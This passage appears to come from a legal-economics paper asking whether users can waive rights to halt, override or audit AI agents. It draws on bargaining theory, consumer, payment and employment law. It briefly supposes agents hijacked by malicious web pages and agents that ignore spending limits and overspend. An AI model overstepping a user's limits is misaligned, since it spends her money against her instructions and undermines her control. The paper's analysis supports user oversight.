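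Charging for a halt therefore makes more sense when the user has changed her mind than when the agent is faulty. Telling these cases apart requires a record of what the agent did, so charging for halts depends on a right to audit that is free or nearly free. Countermanding an instruction can often be free too, since canceling an order the shop hasn't yet packed may cost nobody anything.

### Bargaining through an agent that can't back down

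Some users might want to give up the power to override their agents because it would help them bargain. Suppose a woman is selling a piano that is worth $500 to her and $1,000 to a buyer. If they split the gain evenly, the price is $750. But if her agent refuses to go below $900 and she can't overrule it, a buyer who believes this will pay $900, because he still comes out $100 ahead. If he knows she can always overrule the agent, he can refuse to pay $900 and tell the agent to ask her for a lower price.

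Thomas Schelling, who described the boy with too few blankets, made this kind of commitment central to the study of bargaining. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) treats bargaining as a contest in which each side interprets the other's moves and knows the other is doing the same. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, follows Schelling in explaining the ability to commit by what a party would lose by backing down. A non-waivable power to countermand would let a seller back down with little loss, so buyers would have less reason to believe that $900 was final.

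Preventing the seller from getting the extra $150 costs society nothing, because the buyer would be the one paying it. The piano is sold at either price, and the total gain is $500 in both cases.

Such commitments can even reduce the total, because the seller doesn't know exactly what each buyer would pay. Suppose one buyer in five values the piano at only $850. A flexible agent would sell it to him for $675, but an agent committed to $900 would lose the sale. The seller would still choose the fixed price because, averaged over all buyers, it makes her $85 better off, even though it makes the buyers $155 worse off, for a net loss of $70.

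If the buyer's agent is equally rigid and won't go above $600, there is no sale. *Simultaneous Offers and the Inefficiency of Bargaining* (Dekel, 1990) reaches a similar conclusion about human negotiators, whose bargaining can involve costly delays when the people they represent restrict their flexibility.

### Promises that others rely on

Commitment creates value when someone has to spend money before the user pays. Suppose a workshop can build a desk for a user's oddly shaped room for $400. The desk is worth $900 to the user, who offers $600, and nobody else would want it. If she can halt her agent once the desk is ready and offer $100 instead, the workshop may have to accept. A workshop that expects this won't build the desk, and they lose a joint gain of $500.

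A user can reassure a workshop without giving up the power to halt her agent. If the agent signs a $600 contract with the workshop before work begins, halting the agent afterwards doesn't cancel the contract, so she still owes the money. She can also pay a deposit. A non-waivable power to halt or countermand therefore leaves most of the valuable commitments intact, as long as the law doesn't let her use it to escape contracts her agent has already made.

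Even after signing a contract, the user could refuse to pay unless the workshop lowers the price to $450, and the workshop might agree to avoid a lawsuit. In *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, Jolls (1997) argues that both sides may do better if they can bind themselves in advance not to change their contract, even if both later want to. Existing law doesn't allow this, but Jolls would, at least for sophisticated parties.

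Porat and Sugarman consider a similar ban on renegotiating the price of deals that one side may revoke. They think it could be too drastic, because a party may have an honest reason to ask for a new price, such as changed circumstances. The ban would at least be compatible with a stop right, since a user could be barred from reopening the price of the desk and still be free to halt the agent that ordered it.

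Contracts protect the other side less when they are hard to enforce. The workshop may not sue over $600, and an insolvent firm can't repay its lender. Suppose the lender sees a 4% chance that the small firm will halt its invoice agent and spend $25,000 that the lender can't recover. On a one-year loan of $50,000, the lender would have to charge another $1,000, or two percentage points of interest, to cover the risk. An irrevocable power to collect directly from the firm's customers, which agency law already allows, would remove much of that risk, but the lender would have to do the collecting.

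### When keeping the power looks suspicious

Aghion and Hermalin (1990), in *Legal Restrictions on Private Contracts Can Enhance Efficiency*, answer the common economic objection that restricting contracts either has no effect or stops people from doing what they want. They argue that people sometimes ask for a term because of what it reveals about them. In their main example, an entrepreneur knows her project is likely to succeed but can't prove it to an investor. She promises him a large payment if it fails, perhaps even her house, because an entrepreneur with a worse project would find that promise too risky to copy. She gets better terms but takes on a risk she would rather avoid. If the law forbids such promises, the investor treats every project as average, and both kinds of entrepreneur can end up better off.

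A promise not to halt an agent could work the same way. Suppose half the firms seeking a loan keep tidy books and have a 1% chance of needing to halt their invoice agents, while the other half keep messy books and have a 9% chance. Each halt costs the lender $1,000 in late payments and saves the firm $6,000, so the power to halt is worth $60 to a tidy firm and $540 to a messy one.

If waivers are legal, the lender may assume that any firm that keeps the power is messy and charge it $90, the average cost of a messy firm's halts. The power is worth only $60 to a tidy firm, so it waives. If waivers are void, the lender can't tell the firms apart and charges each of them $50. The tidy firm then gets the power for less than it's worth, the messy firm saves $40, and the lender still covers its costs, so nobody loses.

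This is a good answer to the claim that bans never help, but it doesn't show that banning waivers of the stop right would help. Aghion and Hermalin's result depends on the better-informed side proposing the contract. They find that restrictions can't improve efficiency in this way if a single uninformed party with all the bargaining power sets the terms, as a dominant AI provider might. They also warn that protecting borrowers from the consequences of failure can make them careless. A firm that can always halt the agent might be more willing to miss its payments, which would raise the $50 charge.

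The gain also depends on how many firms of each kind there are. If nine firms in ten were messy, the average charge would be $82, more than the power is worth to a tidy firm. If firms can't use this waiver to look reliable, they may offer something more harmful to lose, such as the owner's house. Aghion and Hermalin leave open whether it helps to ban only some of these ways of looking reliable.

Charging for each halt would solve the problem more directly. If a firm owes the lender $1,000 whenever it halts the agent, the lender no longer cares which firms keep orderly accounts, and no firm pays for another's mistakes. But a firm in trouble may be unable to pay.

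### Who pays for mandatory terms?

Employers and banks have been subject to mandatory terms for decades, and two sets of American laws suggest very different answers about who pays for them.

In the mid-1970s, many employers' health plans covered childbirth less generously than other medical care, or not at all. Twenty-three states outlawed this between 1975 and 1979, and a federal law did so nationally in 1978. *The Incidence of Mandated Maternity Benefits* (Gruber, 1994) estimates that the added cover cost between about 1% and 5% of wages, depending on the worker's age and type of insurance.

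Gruber compared Illinois, New Jersey and New York, which had passed such laws, with five similar states that hadn't. The hourly wages of married women aged 20 to 40 fell by 3.4% in the three states and rose by 2.8% in the others, a gap of 6.2 percentage points. Subtracting the 0.8-point gap among workers whom the laws didn't affect leaves about 5.4 points. Adjusting for differences such as education and industry reduced this to 4.3 points.

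The women therefore seem to have paid for roughly all of the new benefit through lower wages, while the total amount they worked hardly changed. The estimates are imprecise: depending on the method, workers bore 109% to 214% of the cost of the state laws and 59% to 90% of the cost of the federal one. Gruber also had to estimate which workers had insurance. The evidence on related mandates is less settled, and Timpe (2024) quotes a review that found no consensus about how parental leave affects the labor market.

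If AI agents follow this pattern, users will pay for a non-waivable stop right through higher prices. Users can still gain, since someone who pays $5 more for a power they value at $20 is better off. But the right would fail as a way to move money from providers to users. Gruber makes the same point about mandates meant to help a disadvantaged group: if the group pays for the benefit through lower wages, that undoes the redistribution.

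The evidence from credit cards is more encouraging. The CARD Act of 2009 restricted fees on consumer cards but not small-business cards, so Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues could compare the two in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, using data on 160 million accounts from 2008 to 2012. The Act cut cardholders' annual costs by 1.6% of the average amount they borrowed, or about $11.9 billion a year nationally. People with credit scores below 660 saved $57.69 per account each year, compared with $7.59 for people with higher scores.

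Banks didn't appear to recover the money by raising interest rates or lending less. The estimated increase in interest charges was about zero, although the data could not rule out that banks had recovered up to 61% of the lost fees. Agarwal and colleagues explain that such a law can lower customers' total costs only if competition is weak and customers overlook some of the fees. Users do overlook terms of service, but it is less clear that AI providers have large profits to give up.

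More than half of the saving for people with low credit scores came from lower fees for exceeding a credit limit. The Act still let banks charge these fees, once per billing cycle, to customers who had expressly agreed to them. So a rule that customers can waive may achieve a lot if waiving it requires a separate, deliberate choice.

Some borrowers did lose. The Act also limited banks' ability to raise a customer's interest rate as they learned more about her, which made prices more uniform. Nelson (2025), in *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market*, estimates that consumers overall gained at every credit score level. But among borrowers with low scores, more than 30% of the safest were unwilling to pay the new price. Similarly, people who would almost never halt their agents might stop using them if the price had to cover everyone else's halts. Nelson also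 finds that the overall gains would have shrunk or become losses if banks' profit margins hadn't been so high before the Act.

Maternity cover is probably the better guide to the costs for AI agents. A penalty fee only moves money from a customer to a bank, so a bank with large profits can give it up. Care during childbirth takes doctors' time and a stop control takes engineers' time, and someone has to pay for that time however profitable the provider is. Agarwal and colleagues had only two years of data after the Act, too little to show its effects on long-term investments such as computer systems. Such investments may be among the largest costs for AI agents.

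### Building the controls and keeping the records

Published cost estimates for a dependable stop control are hard to find. The provider has to connect the control to every account the agent uses and handle tasks that a halt leaves unfinished. Shorter-lived credentials make a halt take effect sooner, but the agent must renew them more often, and a failed renewal can interrupt its work.

Most of this cost is fixed. Suppose building and testing the control costs $2 million. A provider with 10 million users pays 20 cents per user, but a new company with 20,000 users pays $100 per user, five times what the power to halt was worth to the shopper. A legal duty to build the control could therefore keep small providers out of the market, unless they can buy a ready-made control.

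These costs are a reason to be careful about requiring the control, but a poor reason to allow waivers. Once the provider has built the control for some users, offering it to the rest costs almost nothing, so a waiver saves the provider only k, the cost of the halts themselves.

Audit is different because the provider has to keep a record for every user, including those who never look. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the log uses five kilobytes of text for each. A year's log comes to about 1.8 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing it for another year costs about 44 cents. If one user in 20 finds a $50 overcharge in her log, the record is worth an average of $2.50 per user. But if the provider also has to save a 500-kilobyte screenshot of every page the agent saw, the cost rises to about $44.

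What the log must contain therefore matters more than whether users can waive it. For a shopping agent, a short text entry listing the offers it considered, the one it chose and the instruction it followed would probably be enough to reveal an overcharge.

Logs also create a privacy risk. If an agent answers a user's messages, its log includes what her friends wrote to her, and anyone who stole the log could read that too. Deleting the log after a month would reduce this risk and save the provider some storage, so there is a better case for letting her agree to early deletion than for letting her give up the power to halt the agent. If the provider keeps the log anyway, to handle complaints or improve its product, hiding it from her saves almost nothing and leaves her friends just as exposed.

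## What do consumer protections show?

Several consumer laws let people withdraw a permission they have given, much as a user does when she halts an agent. A bank customer can stop a series of automatic payments, and someone who has let a company use her personal data can withdraw her consent. Lawmakers have barred people from signing away some of these powers. But an American court has held that a man lost such a power by signing a car lease.

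### Stopping an automatic payment

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a 1978 U.S. law, covers payments that a consumer authorizes in advance to recur at regular intervals, such as a $40 gym fee taken from her account each month. Under the U.S. Code's *Preauthorized transfers*, she can stop a payment by telling her bank, orally or in writing, up to three business days before it is due.

She can also end the whole series of payments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, explains how in its commentary on the rule, *§ 1005.10 Preauthorized transfers*. Once a bank learns that she has revoked her authorization, it must block all future payments of that kind to the gym, without waiting for the gym to stop requesting them. The bank may ask her for written proof that she has told the gym, and it can let payments through again if she doesn't send it within 14 days.

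The customer doesn't need the gym's cooperation, because the bank controls the account and owes her a duty of its own. A similar duty on card issuers would help a family whose AI provider ignored a request to halt its shopping agent.

The U.S. Code's *Waiver of rights* (2024) forbids any agreement between a consumer and "any other person" that waives a right under the Act, so neither the gym nor the bank can take this power away by contract. A consumer may still give up a claim to settle a dispute, which makes sense because by then she knows what went wrong and roughly what her claim is worth. A law on AI agents could copy this exception, so that a user whose agent had overspent could drop her complaint in return for a refund.

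Lenders generally can't require automatic repayment as a condition of a consumer loan, but the CFPB lets them offer a lower interest rate to borrowers who choose it, as long as they also offer that type of loan without automatic repayment. These borrowers can still stop the automatic payments. They will owe the debt either way, and loan contracts commonly end the discount if the automatic payments stop.

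A provider could treat its users the same way. It could pay the user with the $50 limit her $3 at the end of each month in which she hadn't halted the agent. She would get her discount and keep the power to halt, and losing $3 would be too little to deter her in an emergency.

The Act helps much less with an agent's ordinary purchases. A weekly grocery box probably counts as a regular payment, but a pair of shoes the agent buys when the price drops doesn't. Three business days' notice also can't stop a purchase the agent will make in ten minutes. And because the Act protects only consumers, the small firm with the invoice agent can't use it.

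It is also unclear whether an agent can set up a recurring payment. According to the CFPB, only the consumer may authorize one; a merchant, for example, cannot do so on her behalf. A user whose agent signed her up for monthly coffee deliveries could argue that she never validly agreed to the payments. The seller would reply that the agent was only the tool she used to agree.

### Withdrawing consent to the use of data

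Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people withdraw their consent to the use of their personal data at any time. Withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. If a user used one tap to let an agent read her email, a provider that relies on her consent can't make her call a support line to withdraw it.

Withdrawing consent affects only what happens afterward. If she consents on Monday and withdraws on Friday, it was still lawful for the agent to read her email during the week. The provider must then stop, and she can ask it to erase what it collected if it has no other legal ground for keeping the data.

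The weakness of Article 7(3) is that it applies only when a company relies on consent. The GDPR also lets a company use data it needs to perform its contract with the person. A provider can plausibly argue that an agent has to read a user's calendar to book appointments. If that is right, the user can stop the agent from reading it only by ending the contract. A provider therefore has some influence over whether its users have the right to withdraw consent.

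Article 15 of the GDPR is closer to a right to audit. It entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, whatever its legal ground for processing them, and the log of a user's shopping agent would mostly be personal data. But the company normally has a month to respond, so the agent may repeat a mistake long before the user receives the copy.

### Fourteen days to change one's mind

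The European Union's *Consumer Rights Directive* (2011) goes further by letting consumers withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. The period starts when goods arrive or, for services, when the consumer makes the contract. If the seller never told her about the right, she gets another 12 months.

When a consumer withdraws from a purchase, the seller must refund the price and standard delivery. She usually pays to return goods, and she pays for any loss in their value if she did more than test them. If she asked for a service to begin at once, she pays for the part she used. For example, if she subscribes to an AI agent for 30 days at €12, asks to start immediately, and withdraws after five days, she owes €2.

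Article 25 of the EU Consumer Rights Directive makes a consumer's rights under the directive mandatory, so a contract term that waives or restricts them doesn't bind her. But under Article 16(m), she can lose the right to withdraw from a purchase of digital content, such as a film she downloads. For that to happen, she must expressly agree that the supply will begin during the 14-day withdrawal period and acknowledge that she will lose her right, and the seller must then send her confirmation. If any of these steps is missing, she can still withdraw and doesn't have to pay for the film.

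The exception for digital content exists because a consumer can't give back a film she has watched. But an AI agent provides a continuing service, so stopping it on day ten still prevents whatever it would have done on day eleven. The Consumer Rights Directive has a separate exception for digital services, which removes the right to withdraw only once the seller has fully performed the service. A user who subscribes to an agent can therefore probably withdraw at any time in the first 14 days, even if she has already started using it.

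After that, the directive no longer helps an investor leave, even if her agent is hijacked in month three. She couldn't return the shares the agent bought either, because there is no right to withdraw from purchases whose price depends on financial markets. Otherwise a buyer could hold shares for 13 days and return any that had fallen.

Since June 2026, a 2023 amendment to European law has required businesses that sell through a website or app to provide a function there for withdrawing from the contract. Users who have a right to withdraw therefore have a place to exercise it, which makes the rule a useful model for a right to halt an agent.

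### Is a no-halt clause unfair?

If a European family's contract for a shopping agent barred them from halting it, their best legal recourse would probably be the European Union's *Unfair Contract Terms Directive* (1993). Under the directive, a standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract normally continues. If the clause were unfair, the family could therefore halt the agent and normally keep their subscription.

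The directive doesn't mention AI agents, a gap that the European Law Institute's model rules for digital assistants try to fill. It does include a list of terms that may be unfair, and several are close to the ways in which a provider could restrict the power to stop an agent:

- A no-halt clause that the family never had a real chance to read resembles a term that irrevocably binds consumers to conditions they couldn't get to know.
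- A $500 charge for halting early might count as disproportionately high compensation, if the contract treats halting as a breach.
- A clause that keeps the agent's log secret might unduly restrict the evidence available to a user who wants to sue.
- A power to remove the stop control without a valid reason resembles a power to change the product at will.

A court would still have to judge each clause in its context. Under the preamble to the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, courts should consider whether the consumer had an inducement to agree, so a provider that gave consumers a real discount for accepting the clause would have a better defense than one that gave nothing.

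The investor's lock might survive, because courts can't review the main subject matter of a contract for fairness if the contract describes it in plain language. Her provider could say that an agent she can't halt for a year is the main thing it sold her. The family's provider sold grocery shopping, and the no-halt clause is incidental to that. The directive could therefore distinguish the two cases better than a flat ban on waiver would.

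This flexibility creates uncertainty, since nobody knows whether a clause is unfair until a court decides. Consumer organizations can help by challenging standard terms before a customer is harmed. But the directive covers only contract terms, so it doesn't require a product to have a stop control. It also excludes business users, even a bakery that accepted the same terms as a family.

### Consent as part of a bargain

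The leading case against a power to withdraw is *Reyes v. Lincoln Automotive Financial Services* (2017), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Alberto Reyes leased a car in 2012, and the lease included his consent to automated calls. He later stopped paying. He says he wrote to Lincoln in June 2013 to ask it not to call his cell phone, but Lincoln says it never received the letter. Lincoln called him 530 times in all, 389 of them with recorded messages, and he sued for $720,000.

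The Telephone Consumer Protection Act forbids such calls without the consumer's prior consent but doesn't specify whether she can withdraw it. Two other appeals courts had already held that she can. The Second Circuit distinguished those cases because the consumers had only given their phone numbers when applying for credit and had received nothing in return for their consent. Reyes had consented as part of a contract, which one party can't change alone. A jury might have believed that he sent the letter, but it had no legal effect. The court held that it didn't matter that Lincoln could have leased him the car without the clause.

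This is harsher than the rule for human agents. A principal can always dismiss a human agent if she pays damages, but Reyes couldn't make Lincoln stop even by paying.

Lincoln, however, was calling Reyes for its own benefit, to collect a debt. A shopping agent buys things in the user's name, so agency law is the better comparison. A provider could still rely on *Reyes*, particularly if courts treat the agent as a tool to which agency law doesn't apply.

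Reyes warned that businesses could defeat the telephone law by putting consent clauses into their standard contracts. The judges were sympathetic but left the problem to Congress, because they wouldn't assume that Congress had meant to change ordinary contract law unless the statute contained express language to that effect. Unlike the telephone law, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act contains such language. If a legislature gave users a right to halt their agents "at any time" without addressing contracts, courts might enforce waivers of that right.

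### American rules on revocation since *Reyes*

The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, followed *Reyes* in *Medley v. DISH Network* (2020). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which makes rules under the telephone law, has focused on how consumers withdraw consent and how much a withdrawal covers.

In 2015 the FCC ruled that consumers could revoke consent to automated calls in any reasonable way. In 2024 it gave callers at most ten business days to comply. It also decided that a single revocation should end every kind of automated call that needs consent, but it postponed that requirement twice, most recently to January 31, 2027, and then replaced it.

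The replacement dates from October 1, 2026, and was due to take effect on November 25. According to *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, a caller may now treat a "stop" reply to one kind of informational message as covering only that kind. A "stop" reply to marketing still ends all marketing from that caller. Callers may also require people to revoke consent by one method, such as a keypress, a standard text reply or a website, if they clearly disclose it in the call or message.

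The FCC explained its reasons in a September draft, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026). Someone who is tired of payment reminders may still want fraud alerts from the same bank. Consumer groups and industry both supported the narrower reading, and no commenter opposed it. Callers had also complained that they needed staff to interpret unusual requests, which was slow and expensive.

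These arguments carry over only partly to AI agents. If a user types "stop" while her agent is ordering shoes, she may want to stop the order or the whole agent. A phone company that interprets her request too narrowly sends her another unwanted message, but an agent that makes the same mistake spends her money. It would be safer for the agent to stop everything and then ask what she meant. A single official stop button is easier to make reliable than a rule that any clear request counts, but if the button breaks, the user needs the provider to accept a stop request by email.

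The 2026 changes don't settle whether a consumer can withdraw consent that she gave as part of a bargain. Even if the FCC decided that she could, courts might disagree, because the US Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that trial courts don't have to accept the FCC's reading of the telephone law. *Reyes* therefore remains a serious obstacle for consumers who have signed contracts containing such consent.

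### What each power undoes

| Power | What the person withdraws | When | Price | Completed acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-payment right (US) | Permission for recurring payments | Three business days before the payment | Often a bank fee; any debt remains | Past payments stand |
| Withdrawal of data consent (EU) | Permission to use personal data | At any time | None | Earlier use stays lawful |
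| Withdrawal from online purchases (EU) | The contract itself | Usually within 14 days | Return postage, excess wear or services used | The sale is reversed |
| Withdrawal of consent to automated calls (US) | Permission to call | At any time, unless the consent was part of a bargain | None | Past calls stay lawful |

The power to undo a completed sale lasts only two weeks and has many exceptions because it takes back something the seller already had. Stopping future payments or future use of data disrupts much less, so lawmakers can allow it for as long as the arrangement lasts. Halting an agent also affects only what happens next. The European and banking rules therefore support giving users an easy way to halt an agent at any time, but they don't support requiring a refund whenever a user does so.

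Consumer protections offer less support for overriding the lender's deal with the small firm. A person who withdraws her data or stops a gym payment rarely destroys the security for someone else's loan. The right to stop payments comes closest, since it lets a borrower interrupt her repayments. But a consumer lender knows about this right when it sets the interest rate, and it can still sue for the debt.

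### Who uses these rights, and what are they for?

People use some of these rights often and others rarely. Researchers at the University of Bamberg estimated that German customers returned about a quarter of the parcels they ordered online in 2021, although some shops accept returns that the law doesn't require. By contrast, the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed American businesses that must offer a cooling-off period and reported in 2014 that few of their customers canceled.

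The difference probably arises because a dress that doesn't fit is an obvious problem with an easy remedy, while a customer who has signed a contract at her door may not remember the notice about canceling, or may be content. So if few users ever halt their agents, the power to do so will cost providers little, because they bear the cost of a halt only when one happens, but its rare use won't show that the power is worthless to users.

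Omri Ben-Shahar and Eric Posner give an economic explanation for withdrawal rights in *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law* (2011). A buyer often can't judge a product until she has it, but the product loses value while she tries it. A right to withdraw makes sense when what she learns is worth more than that lost value.

Suppose a shop sells a chair at its cost of $200. The chair is worth $300 to a buyer if she finds it comfortable and $100 if she doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If she can't return it, she pays $200 for a chair worth $200 to her on average, so she expects to gain nothing. Now suppose she can return it after trying it for a week, and the shop can resell a returned chair for $170. Half the time she keeps the chair and gains $100. The other half she returns it, which wastes $30. The average gain after subtracting that waste is $35.

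As with a charge for halting an agent, the right to return a product works best if the buyer pays the $30 herself, because she then returns the chair only if it is worth less to her than the $170 the shop can get for it. Under European law, however, a buyer doesn't pay for wear from ordinary testing.

On this account, there is little need to make the right mandatory where customers understand it. American shops often accept returns even when no law requires them to, presumably because customers will pay for the reassurance. A provider might let people try an agent for the same reason.

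But a trial period only helps with problems a user can discover early. If she learns within a week that she dislikes the shoes her agent picks, she can cancel, and the provider could fairly charge her for work it had begun. The trial won't help her if a malicious web page hijacks the agent in month three. Unlike a right to return a product, the power to halt a faulty agent needs to last for as long as she uses it.

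### When the shopping agent overspends

Suppose the family tells its agent to spend no more than $150 on groceries, and the agent buys a $640 coffee machine. The payment goes through because it is within the card's monthly limit. In America, the family's chance of getting its money back depends heavily on how it paid.

If an AI agent uses a consumer's debit card for a purchase she didn't intend, she probably can't recover the money from her bank. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, American law presumes that a consumer authorized a transfer if she gave the agent her credentials, even if the agent went beyond what she intended. That changes once she tells the bank that she has revoked the agent's permission. If she presses "stop" in the provider's app on Wednesday and the agent buys something else on Thursday, the bank may still treat Thursday's payment as authorized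 because nobody told it she had revoked permission. A right to halt would protect her better if the provider had to notify the bank.

With a credit card, the agent's apparent authority probably still makes the payment authorized. But the family can also dispute a purchase that it didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. If the family refuses the coffee machine at the door, it may get its money back, and Goodwin expects the shop to bear the loss in practice. The shop did nothing wrong, and the provider whose software ignored the limit pays nothing unless someone makes a claim against it.

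The least settled question is whether the family can recover from the provider. No statute answers it, so Goodwin expects courts to decide case by case, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. The coffee machine is an easy case because the family set a clear limit. The case is harder if an agent books a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The traveler would say the ticket obviously had to be usable, and the provider would say she never stated that condition.

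Either way, the user needs the record of her instructions. Visa requires companies that offer payments by AI agents to verify the user's instructions, enforce her limits and keep transaction records. Those rules protect the card network, and a company that must keep records doesn't necessarily have to show them to her. Without a right to audit, she may have to argue from memory against a company that has the records.

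In the European Union, the family could avoid most of this argument by returning the coffee machine within 14 days. It would pay the postage but wouldn't have to prove that the agent had disobeyed. The right doesn't cover fresh food, made-to-measure curtains or a hotel room for a particular night. If the agent is about to buy one of those by mistake, the family has to halt or override it in time, or rely on a claim against the provider.

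A bakery whose agent made the same mistake would have fewer options. In America, a business and its bank can agree on a security procedure, and if the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally binds the business even if nobody authorized it. European withdrawal rights don't cover purchases for a business. The bakery therefore depends much more than the family on what its provider's terms allow.

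## What do worker protections show?

Employment law has long dealt with people who sign away their rights because they need the pay. According to the book chapter *Waivability of Employment Rights*, the principle that employees can't waive their rights is basic to employment law across the developed world, but it doesn't apply uniformly. Workers can't waive some rights at all, and can waive others only if they can reclaim them later or if their employer follows a set procedure.

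### Wages that nobody can sign away

In *Brooklyn Savings Bank v. O'Neil* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a night watchman's release of rights under the Fair Labor Standards Act was void. He had worked in a bank's office building for nearly two years without the overtime pay the Act required. Two years after he left, the bank offered him the $423.16 in overtime it owed if he released all his other rights under the Act. He signed and took the check, then sued for a second payment of the same size, which the Act awards because late wages do harm that is hard to prove. The Court reached the same result for a box-factory worker who had accepted $500 when both he and his employer knew that more was due.

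The Court's first reason was unequal bargaining power. Workers on less than the minimum wage are unlikely to have savings, so an employer that owes them money can get a release by offering part of it quickly. The Court also wanted to deter employers from gambling on breaking the law. Finally, an employer whose workers sign releases more readily would have an advantage over its competitors. The Court quoted a congressional report that extends this concern to the competitors' workers, whose conditions would be at risk.

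Three justices dissented in the watchman's case. They agreed that nobody could waive the wages themselves, but they didn't think Congress had placed workers "so far in tutelage" that they couldn't release a claim for extra damages.

The Fair Labor Standards Act didn't mention waiver, and Congress had even removed from the bill a clause that banned it. The majority inferred the ban from the Act's purpose. The judges in *Reyes*, the case about automated calls, refused to draw a similar inference from the telephone law.

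The ban on releasing wage claims is stricter than the American rule on automatic payments, which allows settlements. The Court did not decide whether a worker and an employer may settle an honest disagreement about what is owed.

In Britain, the *Employment Rights Act 1996, Section 203* voids an agreement to exclude the Act's protections or to stop someone from bringing a claim to an employment tribunal. An employee can still settle a particular complaint in writing, but normally only after an independent adviser has explained what she would be giving up, or with the help of the state conciliation service.

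American law protects workers' claims to wages better than their access to court. Estlund points out in *Between Rights and Contract* that most employment rights can't be waived, yet workers sign arbitration agreements that give up their right to take future disputes to court. An AI provider could similarly accept users' right to halt their agents but require private arbitration for every complaint about a failed halt. That may be tolerable for a user seeking a refund, but it's useless to someone who needs an order to stop the agent today.

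### The right to quit

Alonzo Bailey, a farm laborer in Alabama, agreed to work for a year at $12 a month and took $15 in advance. He left after little more than a month. Alabama law treated quitting without repaying the advance as evidence that he had meant to defraud his employer from the start, and he wasn't allowed to testify about his unstated intentions. He was sentenced to a $30 fine and costs, or 136 days of hard labor. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law for violating the constitutional ban on involuntary servitude. Bailey might still owe the $15, but the state couldn't use criminal punishment to keep him at work.

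Florida had a similar law, under which a man who took a $5 advance and didn't do the work was sentenced to a $100 fine or 60 days in jail. The Court struck that law down too, in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), reasoning that the right to quit helps even workers who stay, because employers have more reason to treat workers decently when they can leave.

Civil courts are also unwilling to order people to work. In the English case *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), a singer who had promised to perform at one London theater accepted a better offer from another. The court wouldn't order her to sing at the first theater, but it forbade her to sing at the second. A British statute now bars courts from compelling an employee to work.

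Merchant sailors used to be an exception. In 1897 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the authorities to arrest sailors who deserted, partly because desertion could leave a ship without a crew at a critical moment. Congress abolished imprisonment for desertion in 1915. Stopping an AI agent halfway through a series of trades raises a similar concern, but software can be programmed to finish or unwind a dangerous step before it stops. The concern therefore justifies a short delay at most.

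All of these rules protect workers, but a right to halt an AI agent would protect the user, who is in the position of Bailey's employer. Courts let Bailey leave because forcing him to stay would have taken over his body and his time. A user who can't halt her shopping agent loses some control of her money, but nobody forces her to work. The forced labor cases therefore can't establish that she should be unable to waive her power to halt the agent.

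The law gives less protection to an employer's power to stop using someone's services. Most American employers can dismiss workers at will, but they can promise not to. A university that grants a professor tenure can't dismiss her just because it has changed its mind, and courts enforce union contracts under which an arbitrator can order an employer to take a worker back. In Britain, an employer that refuses to obey a tribunal's order to reinstate someone usually pays an extra 26 to 52 weeks' wages instead. These limits exist to protect workers' livelihoods, a reason that doesn't apply to software.

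The comparison with employment is awkward because a user gives instructions, as an employer does, but accepts terms written by a larger company, as many workers do. The rules on how workers consent to such terms are more relevant to AI agents than the rules on forced labor.

### An opt-out that the worker can cancel

Under the Working Time Regulations 1998, British workers may not work more than 48 hours a week on average, normally measured over 17 weeks, unless they agree in writing to opt out. A worker who opts out can cancel at any time by giving seven days' notice. The agreement can require longer notice, up to three months, but it can't take away the power to cancel.

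Suppose a warehouse worker opts out and averages 55 hours a week. When her child is born, she gives notice, and a week later the limit applies to her again. Her employer has that week to rearrange shifts. It can't dismiss or otherwise punish her for canceling, although she loses the pay for the hours she no longer works.

This is close to Porat and Sugarman's limited inalienability, with a notice period added to protect the other party. It protects a worker less if she doesn't know she can cancel or is afraid to. An employer can also give a new recruit the opt-out along with her contract, when she is least likely to refuse.

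But under the same regulations, an employer can't pay a worker to give up her statutory annual leave while she keeps the job. Most truck drivers can't opt out of the separate limits on their working time, which exist partly for road safety. Overlong hours can endanger other road users as well as the driver who agreed to them, just as a faulty invoice agent can harm people besides the user who accepted the risk.

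A notice period could solve part of the lender's problem. If the small firm had to give 30 days' notice before redirecting its customers' payments, the lender would have time to arrange to collect its share directly.

Even seven days could be far too long for the trading agent if someone has hijacked it. A week's notice is reasonable for an employer's shift schedule, which changes slowly, but few agents work that slowly.

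### Time to think before signing

Americans aged 40 or over can give up existing claims of age discrimination by signing a release, which lawyers call a waiver, often in return for severance pay. The Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990 requires the employer to write the release in language the worker can understand, refer specifically to her rights under the age-discrimination law, offer her something she wasn't already owed, and advise her in writing to consult a lawyer.

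She then gets at least 21 days to consider the offer, or 45 if the employer is making it to a group. After she signs, she has seven days to change her mind, and the release has no effect until those days have passed. She may sign before the 21 days are over, but she and her employer can't agree to shorten the seven-day period.

In a group layoff, the employer must also disclose the job titles and ages of the people it selected and of those it didn't. Without that information, a 58-year-old can't tell whether the company mostly dismissed older workers, so she can't judge what her claim is worth. Similarly, a user whose agent has overspent can't judge her claim if she hasn't seen the agent's log. A provider that wants her to accept a refund and drop her complaint should have to show her the log first.

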